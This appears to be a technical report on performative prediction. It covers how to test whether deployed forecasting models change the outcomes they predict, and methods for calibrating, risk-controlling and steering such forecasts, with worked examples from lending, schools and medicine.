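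They also tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommendations at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They detected an effect of position in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 recommendations. Because the prediction here was an item's placement and not a forecast that anyone read, the result is more useful for judging sample sizes than for learning how people respond to predictions.

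A null result doesn't prove that the predictions had no influence. The effect may be too small for the sample to detect, or benefits to some people may cancel out harm to others, as in the earlier example of a treatment that helped half of a group of patients and harmed the rest. The developer can look for opposing effects by comparing outcomes within groups chosen in advance, but each group must then be large enough to test on its own. The test also has to run until the outcomes are known, which for two-year default rates means at least two years after the final loan. Stopping early would leave out borrowers who default later.

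The main drawback is that people receive predictions the developer knows are arbitrary. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for a prediction that influences whether a patient receives palliative care. A developer can reduce the harm by making small changes, as researchers did in the search-ranking experiment when they swapped results near the top of the page, or by randomizing only people close to a decision cutoff. With either method, the developer can measure only the effect of the changes actually made.

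Adam and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that avoids random predictions. It compares a model's true positive rate, the share of actual positives it identifies, before and after deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl rebuilt the method from its published description and found it less consistent than random assignment, even though it used all of each dataset and random assignment used only a tenth. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that something other than the model, such as a recession, caused the change.

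### The checkerboard test

Predictions can change which cases arrive as well as how they turn out. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for this in data streams, where new cases keep coming in. Suppose an online marketplace screens advertisements for fraud, and sellers whose ads it approves send in more like them. The test would work as follows:

1. The marketplace divides ads into price bands and gives neighboring bands opposite predictions. For example, it approves every ad under $50 and rejects every dearer one, whatever its model would have predicted.
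2. After a set number of ads, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions. Plotted by price and time, they look like a checkerboard.
3. It finds out which ads were honest and which were fraudulent. For each kind, it compares the first and last 100 ads of every trial to see how the numbers changed where the prediction was correct and where it was wrong.
4. After many trials, it uses a statistical test to check whether the changes under correct predictions differ from those under wrong ones.

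If honest ads under $50 become more common whenever the marketplace approves them and rarer whenever it rejects them, the predictions are probably causing the change. A holiday that brought in more of these ads would do so whether the marketplace was approving or rejecting them.

In simulations with 100,000 cases, the test detected more feedback in longer trials because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no feedback, the test still reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setup. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but they had set the significance level at 1%, so a positive result is weaker evidence of feedback than its p-value suggests.

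They also added simulated feedback to three real datasets. The test detected the feedback almost perfectly in data on water quality and loans, except when it was very weak. It detected none in credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 cases would contain any fraud.

In the simulations, detection fell sharply when sudden outside changes came more often than once per trial. Gradual drift was less of a problem, but Gower-Winter and colleagues describe how it could mislead the test. If inflation raised the prices in many ads from $48 to $52 during a trial, the marketplace might mistake this for a response to its predictions, or the increase might hide a real response. Longer trials make feedback easier to detect but leave more time for such changes. An outside cycle that matched the swaps would be especially misleading,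 so choosing each trial's pattern at random would be safer than alternating.

The test works best before a model has been in use for long. If the model has already brought the data to a stable state, the mix of cases no longer changes, even if the model's influence is strong. In the simulations, detection rates fell noticeably when such a model handled even a quarter of the cases. A null result may therefore mean that the model has already had its full effect.

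This test also requires misclassifying cases on purpose. The marketplace would have to approve ads it believed were fraudulent and turn away honest sellers. A music service could tolerate such mistakes, but a bank screening payments for fraud probably could not. Gower-Winter and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a live system.

### Learning the effect from past predictions

A developer who can't alter predictions may still be able to learn their effect from old records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang propose training a second model to predict the outcome from both a person's features and the prediction that person received. The aim is to estimate

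M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The developer could then enter the predictions of a planned model and estimate the outcomes before deploying it.

It is hard to tell whether a deployed model's predictions changed outcomes, because the model calculates them from features that may also affect those outcomes. Suppose a borrower's default probability is 0.2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is the share of income spent on debt payments and ŷ is a credit bureau's forecast, calculated as 0.4x. Borrowers who spend half their income on debt payments get a forecast of 20%, and 20% of them default. A researcher can't tell from these records whether debt, the forecast or both caused the defaults. If only debt mattered, cutting the forecast to 10% would leave the default rate at 20%. If only the forecast mattered, the rate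 would fall to 10%. Under the true formula, it would fall to 15%. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because all borrowers who spend the same share of income on debt payments get the same forecast.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that the effect can be learned under any of three conditions:

- The predictions include some randomness, for example because the developer adds noise to protect privacy. If borrowers with the same debt get forecasts of 18% or 22% by chance, 19% of the first group and 21% of the second will default, which reveals the effect of 0.5. It would take about 6,300 borrowers per group to detect that gap with 80% power. The noise has to cover the predictions that a new model would make.
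- The deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If debt affects defaults in a straight line but the forecast also depends on x², any curve in the default rate must come from the forecast. The effects of the features and the forecast must also add together, with the forecast's effect proportional to its size.
- The predictions fall into categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while the direct effect of the features is smooth. A sudden jump in outcomes where the category changes must then come from the prediction. If the two effects add together, the result applies to everyone. Otherwise it applies only to people near the jump.

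Randomness is the most dependable of these conditions because the developer can create it. The other two rest on assumptions about how features affect outcomes, which the developer can't confirm from the same records. If the effect of debt on defaults were actually curved, a developer relying on the second condition would wrongly attribute the curve to the forecast. In simulations based on US census data, the second model worked well under each condition, but the researchers had generated the outcomes to fit their assumptions. When none of the conditions held, the second model was less accurate with the predictions than without them.

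The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. It therefore doesn't apply when people game the model, or when navigation forecasts congest a road.

This test takes little work, and unless the developer adds noise, it changes nobody's prediction. Like the estimate of feedback from successive retrainings, it relies on records the developer should already keep. But a null result may mean only that the predictions varied too little for an effect to show. Perdomo and colleagues got a null result in Wisconsin, where the state trained new models every year, so similar students could get slightly different scores. When the researchers predicted graduation from student records, adding the system's scores and labels raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. They found no sign that the predictions had affected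 graduation, but they caution that the differences from year to year may not have been random enough to reveal an effect.

### The Wisconsin dropout cutoff

Perdomo and colleagues also compared students just above and below the cutoffs between risk labels. The system estimated each student's chance of graduating on time, with a margin of about three points either way. It labeled students high-risk if that whole range was below 78.5%, low-risk if it was all above 78.5%, and moderate-risk if it included 78.5%. A student with an estimate of 75% was therefore high-risk and one with an estimate of 76% was moderate-risk, although the two were nearly alike. The department advised schools to help high-risk students first, but did not require it.

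The labels separated students well. Among about 215,000 eighth graders, nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80.

To estimate the effect of the high-risk label, the researchers took the 1,888 students whose upper score, u, was within one point of the cutoff, t = 0.785. They used only districts that had logged in at least once a year. They then fitted a separate straight line on each side:

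Y = α + τB + β(u − t)B + γ(u − t).

Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 for students below the cutoff. In this regression discontinuity design, the effect of the label is τ, the gap between the fitted lines at the cutoff. The estimate would be misleading if schools could push students across the cutoff, but scores did not bunch on either side, and the students on both sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

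The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are compatible with no effect. The estimate for the high-risk label was 5.7 points using students within half a point of the cutoff and 2.4 points using those within two points, and both intervals included zero.

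The apparent jump in graduation at the Wisconsin cutoff is a plausible example of a response to a threshold, but the study was too small to establish it. The standard error was about 3.5 points, so an effect had to be close to ten points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 4.8 points as reliably would take about 7,700 students near the cutoff, four times as many as the study had from four years of data.

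The scores were consistently too low. White students with a score of about 35% graduated at a rate of 80%, as did non-White students with a score of about 60%. Successful help for students at risk would produce an error in this direction. But the two estimated label effects, which are uncertain, add up to only seven points, so the help would have to be several times more effective for students far below the cutoff to explain a 45-point error. Most of the error probably has another cause. Perdomo and colleagues call the overall miscalibration benign because students with higher scores still graduated at higher rates. But they warn that schools working up from the lowest scores would reach White students before non-White students with the same risk.

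A threshold comparison uses decisions that schools have already made, so it adds no ethical burden beyond the use of student records. But it measures only the effect of the label near the cutoff. If counselors looked at the scores and ignored the labels, or helped moderate-risk students just as much, graduation would not jump at the cutoff even if the system worked. Schools may also have done nothing different for high-risk students, or the help may have failed. Records of what schools did would have distinguished between these explanations.

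A randomized trial of whole schools avoids the problem of a narrow cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 that assigned an early warning system to about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had trouble using the system, and a year was too short to see whether most students would graduate.

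### How much testing a model needs

Fybish and Susnjak offer a rough way to decide which models are worth testing. Their matrix rates a model by how strongly it changes the data later used to train or evaluate it, and by how serious the consequences of that change are, with an example for each combination.

| Strength of influence | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershocks | Retail stock planning | One-time exploit of a market |
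| Medium | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Bail decisions |
| High | Computer game characters | Surge pricing for rides | Credit scoring |

Impact here means only the consequences of the model's influence on its own data. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives, but Fybish and Susnjak rate its impact as low because it doesn't alter the storm. The rating depends on what the model predicts, since a forecast of deaths from the same hurricane would change the number of deaths if it persuaded people to leave.

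For models with weak influence and low or medium impact, they recommend ordinary drift monitoring. When influence is stronger but impact is low, they consider automatic retraining safe. For every high-impact model, they want human oversight to take priority over automatic retraining, even if the model's influence seems weak.

Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. To rate the strength of a model's influence, a developer also has to estimate what a test would measure. Before the Wisconsin study, someone might reasonably have rated the dropout system's influence as high, because its purpose was to change outcomes and most districts used it. Developers can usually judge the possible harm with more confidence, so the amount of testing should depend on the possible harm.

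A music service can log its predictions and randomize a small share of them at little risk. For aftershock forecasts, logging and ordinary monitoring are enough. Credit scoring and bail decisions need the most evidence, but arbitrary predictions also do the most harm there. Developers of those models should start with threshold comparisons and existing records, and randomize only among people close to a cutoff. If the estimate is as imprecise as Wisconsin's, they should plan for both no effect and the largest plausible effect until they have data on more outcomes.

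## Calibrating a model to the response it will provoke

A forecaster who can anticipate how people will respond to a forecast may be able to publish one that remains right after they do. Economists proved in the 1950s that such a forecast exists if people's response varies gradually with the forecast. Newer methods can make forecasts right on average even when the response changes abruptly, and others limit losses or report a set of likely outcomes instead of a probability. But a forecast can be right and still be useless or harmful, so researchers disagree about whether accuracy is the right goal for a model that influences people.

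### Why a correct public forecast can exist

Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to support the underdog, so each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by half a point. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate will get 51%. A forecast of 51.3% will be right, because it lowers the candidate's share by about 0.7 points.

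In 1954, Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. In the poll example, the vote share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so some forecast must equal the vote share it produces.

Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't change smoothly, but this hardly matters in a large electorate. If no small change in the forecast moves the vote by more than a hundredth of a point, some forecast will be within a hundredth of a point of the result.

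A more serious limitation, which Perdomo points out, is that the proofs show a correct forecast exists but not how to find one efficiently. The pollster in the example could calculate 51.3% only by knowing how voters would react. The proofs also concern one overall figure, so they don't guarantee a correct forecast for each kind of voter.

### A treatment rule that no single forecast fits

Suppose doctors treat every patient whose forecast risk of illness is at least 30%. The risk is 10% with treatment and 50% without it. If the forecast is below 30%, the patients go untreated and half of them fall ill, so the forecast is too low. At 30% or more, they are treated and only 10% fall ill, so the forecast is too high.

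A hospital could instead choose between two forecasts at random. If it forecasts 29% with probability w and 30% otherwise, the average forecast is 0.30 − 0.01w and the average risk is 0.10 + 0.40w. The two averages are equal when w = 0.20/0.41, or about 0.49. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients.

| Forecast | Patients | Treated | Patients who fall ill | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
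| 29% | 488 | No | 244 | 50% |
| 30% | 512 | Yes | 51 | 10% |
| Average: 29.5% | 1,000 | | 295 | 29.5% |

The average forecast is correct, but every patient's forecast is wrong by at least 20 points, and chance decides who gets treatment. If the hospital gave everyone a forecast of 30%, only 100 patients would fall ill instead of 295. A calibration curve would show the mixture's errors only if the hospital started a new group of forecasts exactly at the treatment cutoff.

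The difficulty disappears if the hospital gives a separate forecast for each choice, such as 10% with treatment and 50% without in the radiotherapy example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves more generally that a correct forecast exists if it is conditional on observed facts, such as the treatment, and affects the outcome only through those facts.

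However, the same paper proves that the usual ways of scoring forecasters generally don't reward correct conditional forecasts. Suppose an illness returns in 40% of patients after surgery and 95% without it. An honest forecaster persuades doctors to operate and has an expected squared error of 0.24. A dishonest one could claim that the illness returns in 99% of patients after surgery. Doctors would then not operate, so nobody would test the claim, and the forecaster's correct 95% forecast would have an expected squared error of only 0.05.

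### Performative multicalibration

In 2025 Perdomo proved that a forecaster can do much better than match a single average, even when the response has jumps. The standard is performative multicalibration, which a forecaster meets to within ε if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in a collection C.

Here x is a person's features, p is the forecast the person receives, and y is the outcome after people have reacted to p. Each function c is a test that assigns a weight to each error. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome, as in the 1954 proofs. If c is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the test makes the same comparison within that age group. The weights can also depend on p.

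The mixture of 29% and 30% passes the first test, since 0.488 × 0.21 − 0.512 × 0.20 is about zero. Setting c = p gives slightly more weight to errors at higher forecasts, but the result is still negligible, at −0.001. A test that counts only forecasts of 30% or more gives −0.10. The algorithms Perdomo uses guarantee good results only on tests that change smoothly with the forecast, and this one jumps at 30%. The guarantee therefore does not rule out the error that matters most to these patients.

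To find such a forecaster, Perdomo treats forecasting as a repeated game. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule, and an opponent who knows the rule chooses the next person and outcome to make it look as bad as possible. Researchers already had algorithms that keep the average error on every test close to zero over many rounds, whatever the opponent does. People who react to forecasts can't do more damage than such an opponent, so the same algorithms work for them:

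1. The forecaster publishes a rule, uses it for the next person, and waits for the outcome.
2. It updates the rule using all past forecasts and outcomes.
3. After n rounds, it keeps all n rules. For each new person, it picks one of them at random.

One such algorithm, K29, searches for the forecast p for the current person at which weighted past errors cancel out. A past error gets more weight the more closely the earlier person and forecast resemble the current person and p. This uses the 1954 argument again, but it requires the developer's own weighting formula to be smooth, rather than people's response. In the treatment example, past forecasts just below 30% were too low and those just above were too high, so the search keeps ending near 30%.

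With a collection of 100 tests, Perdomo's formula limits the error on every test, with 95% confidence, to

√(100/n) + 4√((ln 100 + ln 20)/n).

The limit on the error is 21 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes and 2 points after a million. Real errors may be much smaller, but the limit is looser for small groups. The test averages a group's errors over the whole population, so a 2-point limit allows an error of 20 points within a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The forecaster also needs each outcome before the next round, which is practical for clicks but not for defaults that take two years.

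The result covers only cases where a person's outcome depends on that person's own features and forecast. This excludes borrowers who manipulate their features to get a better score and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, drivers whose travel times depend on what the system recommended to others.

### A calibrated forecast that explains nothing

Perdomo also constructs a case in which a forecaster passes every smooth test and is still as inaccurate as possible. Everyone has the same features, and the probability of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses with equal probability between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average. But everyone then gets almost the same forecast, half of them experience the event, and the expected squared error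 is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a fair coin flip.

If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen to only 1% of people, and the expected squared error would be 0.01. A forecast of 100% would have the same expected error, because the event would then happen to 99%. The balanced forecast is accurate only in that publishing it keeps the outcome as uncertain as the forecast implies.

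The problem is general, although this example is artificial. Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster that passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable, and stable forecasts can be far from the best available. Squared error is also a poor guide to which forecast is better. If the event is dropping out of school, a forecast of 0% is far better for students than one of 100%, yet both have the same squared error.

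### Loosening a cutoff in safe steps

A lender may care less about exact probabilities than about keeping losses below a limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give an algorithm for this. Suppose a lender automatically approves applicants whose forecast default risk is at or below a cutoff and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss to control is the share of all applicants whom the model approves and who then default. A cutoff of zero is safe because the model approves practically nobody. From there, the lender proceeds as follows:

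1. It collects outcomes for a sample of applicants at the current cutoff.
2. For each higher cutoff, it adds up three amounts: the loss that cutoff would have produced in the sample, a margin for sampling error, and a margin for the response. The last is τ times the increase in the cutoff.
3. It moves to the highest cutoff at which the total is within the limit.
4. It repeats the process with new applicants and stops when the next increase would be very small.

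The lender needs the last margin because applicants will react to the new cutoff in ways the lender can't predict from data collected under the old one. The number τ must be at least γ, the most that their reaction can change the loss per unit change in the cutoff.

In the invented example below, the limit is 10%, the sampling margin is 2 points and τ is 0.3. The loss is 0.2 times the cutoff in use plus 0.2 times the cutoff that applicants have reacted to.

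| Step | New cutoff | Loss estimated from current data | Sampling margin | Response margin | Loss after applicants react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 7.9% |

The cutoff approaches 20%, where the loss is 8%. Without the response margin, the lender would have moved straight to a cutoff of 40%, expecting a loss of 8%, but would have lost 16%.

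Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, every cutoff used keeps the loss within the limit and the final cutoff brings the loss close to it. They tested this on real credit records with simulated applicants, who lowered their forecast risk by up to 30 points whenever that would get them approved. They set the loss limit at 30%, allowed a 10% chance of failure, and used 2,000 applicants per round. The response strength γ was at most 1.38. The loss stayed within the limit when τ was at least that large, and the final loss also stayed within it at some lower values, including 0.5 and 1.0. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

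The 30% limit was loose. Half of the applicants in this sample defaulted, so the lender could have automatically approved 60% of the defaulters without exceeding it. In a second test, with a realistic default rate of 6.4%, the researchers controlled the average of the worst tenth of losses and needed 10,000 applicants per round.

A lender would face two difficulties that did not arise in the simulation. It usually doesn't know γ, so it has to choose τ from experience, and the guarantee fails if τ is too low. It also needs repayment outcomes for applicants the model did not approve, but applicants whom reviewers reject have none. Even when the method works, it limits losses without correcting the probabilities, so a forecast of 10% can still be wrong if applicants game the score.

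### Prediction sets and the cost of feedback

A developer can report a prediction set, which is a list of outcomes that should include the true one a chosen share of the time, instead of a probability. For a loan, a 90% prediction set can contain "repays", "defaults" or both. A set with both always includes the true outcome but doesn't help the lender predict which it will be. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets from recent outcomes, and it assumes that new cases will resemble them.

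Feedback breaks that assumption. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* proposes retraining the model until it is nearly stable, deploying it, and then building the prediction sets from outcomes collected after deployment. How much data this takes depends on L, defined here as the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model.

The credit bureau from earlier sections shows why. Its borrowers defaulted with probability 0.10 + 0.5p, so L was 0.5 and the stable forecast was 20%. If the underlying risk were 0.11 instead of 0.10, the stable forecast would be 22%, so a one-point error in estimating that risk becomes a two-point error in the forecast. With L = 0.9, underlying risks of 1% and 2% lead to stable forecasts of 10% and 20%. In general, feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − L). Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the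 sample size, the data needed for a given accuracy grow as 1/(1 − L)².

| L | Error multiplied by | Data needed, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 times |

These multiples show how the required sample grows, not its exact size. In the paper's simulations, bringing the share of missed outcomes within two points of the target took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases, or roughly 200 without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase was smaller than in the table because the constant 97 doesn't depend on feedback. The simulations stopped at L = 0.7, so the multiple of 100 at L = 0.9 rests on the theory. For models that don't meet the theory's smoothness conditions, the known guarantee needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9 as without feedback.

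When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful sets for every possible response of that strength. Suppose the default rate is always a tiny amount above the forecast in one market and a tiny amount below it in another. Retraining eventually drives the forecast close to 100% in the first market and close to 0% in the second, so the correct sets are "defaults" and "repays" respectively. But at any one forecast, the two markets have almost the same default rate, and the difference can be too small to detect however many outcomes the developer plans to collect. Some systems with strong feedback may still be predictable, but the developer can't rely on that.

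This is consistent with Perdomo's result that calibration is always achievable. A forecast of 50% for everyone can be calibrated, but a 90% prediction set based on it must include both outcomes.

All of this depends on L, which the developer has to assume or estimate. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on a borrower's default risk times the density of applicants near the cutoff. If a loan changes the risk by 10 points and each one-point band of scores near the cutoff contains 5% of applicants, L is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. A lender could reduce L by moving the cutoff to a range with fewer applicants. If the lender can't do that, an accurate value of L matters more, because a developer who assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 will collect only a quarter of the data needed.

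Pilot deployments can provide an estimate of the response, but that estimate has its own error. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, estimate the response by slightly varying the deployed policy. They also show that confidence regions that include only the sampling error from the latest round of retraining can be far too narrow, because errors from earlier rounds have already changed the data. If each point of error in the forecast moves the next default rate by 0.9 points, the forecast's standard error after many rounds is about 2.3 times what the latest round alone implies. A supposed 95% interval based on that round alone would then contain the stable forecast only about 61% of the time.

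### Lower error through more predictable people

When a forecast p leads to an event with probability q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A model's expected error has two parts, miscalibration and the uncertainty of the event itself. That uncertainty is greatest when the event's probability, q, is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%. A model that can influence q can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable, even if its forecasts of q become less accurate.

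*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a developer would distort a forecast to reduce its error. One example is a drug with a placebo effect, which works better when patients expect it to work. Suppose the cure rate is 0.3 times the published forecast plus 0.7 times an underlying rate of 60%. An honest forecast of 60% is exactly right, but the forecast with the lowest squared error is 67.5%, which raises the cure rate to 62.25%. This forecast overstates the resulting cure rate by more than five points and reduces the error from 0.240 to 0.238.

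Patients gain a little in this case, although exaggerated forecasts could make it harder to find the best drug. But if the underlying cure rate is 40%, the forecast with the lowest error is 32.5%, which lowers the cure rate to 37.75%. Minimizing error makes a good drug work better and a poor one work worse. If the response is 0.5 or stronger, the lowest-error forecast is always 0% or 100%.

The side effects differ when people react against a forecast, as drivers do when they avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy. In Tsoy and colleagues' model, minimizing forecast error can spread traffic more evenly between two roads. But if the app updates quickly and drivers respond strongly, traffic swings from one road to the other.

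An institution can reduce its error further by showing people one model and using another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a bank with two groups of applicants. In a version with invented numbers, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay if the forecast didn't influence them. For each point the published forecast is above or below 50%, the repayment rate rises or falls by 0.2 points.

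| Bank's policy | Forecasts shown | Forecasts used | Actual repayment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable model | 62.5% and 37.5% | The same | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.234 |
| One model with the lowest error | 66.7% and 33.3% | The same | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.233 |
| Two different models | 100% and 0% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0.210 |

With two models, the bank tells the weaker group that none of them will repay, and their repayment rate falls to 30%. The bank's private forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor would find the problem only by comparing them with the forecasts that applicants saw.

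Two models can never do worse for the institution than one, because the institution could always make them the same. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the loss, two models do strictly better whenever the best single model isn't stable. In their simulations of pricing and lending, the institution also did better by deceiving people. Institutions that deceive people may lose customers, so the researchers added a penalty for the difference between the models. A moderate penalty made the models more alike, but the institution still gained from deception. They conclude that self-restraint won't protect users and that regulators should hold institutions accountable. The simulated users never learn from experience that the published model is false, which probably makes deception look easier than it is, although an applicant who gets only one decision from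 a bank has little chance to learn.

### When steering is justified

A model need not avoid influencing outcomes. Perdomo regards influence as the main purpose of predictions about people, as when hospitals forecast disease in order to prevent it. A forecaster who tries only to match outcomes may accept a high rate of illness that a different forecast would have reduced. This happened with the mixture of 29% and 30% forecasts, which resulted in 195 extra cases per 1,000 patients.

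The developer can instead state the desired outcome in the objective, for example by counting each case of illness as a loss. This avoids the main fault of squared error, which rewards predictable outcomes even when they are bad. It also doesn't require false forecasts. The hospital can tell doctors that the risk is 10% with treatment and 50% without, check both figures, and let doctors reduce illness by treating everyone.

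The case for steering is strongest when the people affected want the outcome, such as recovering from an illness or finishing school. It is weaker in lending, where a bank may profit from a change that harms borrowers. Fybish and Susnjak warn that firms with enough influence can steer people toward whatever is most profitable.

A developer can look for this by reporting miscalibration, outcome uncertainty and each group's outcome rate separately. When the bank replaced its stable model with two different ones, its error fell from 0.234 to 0.210. Its private forecasts were perfectly calibrated before and after, so the error fell only because borrowers became more predictable. The group rates show that they became more predictable partly because more of the weaker group defaulted.
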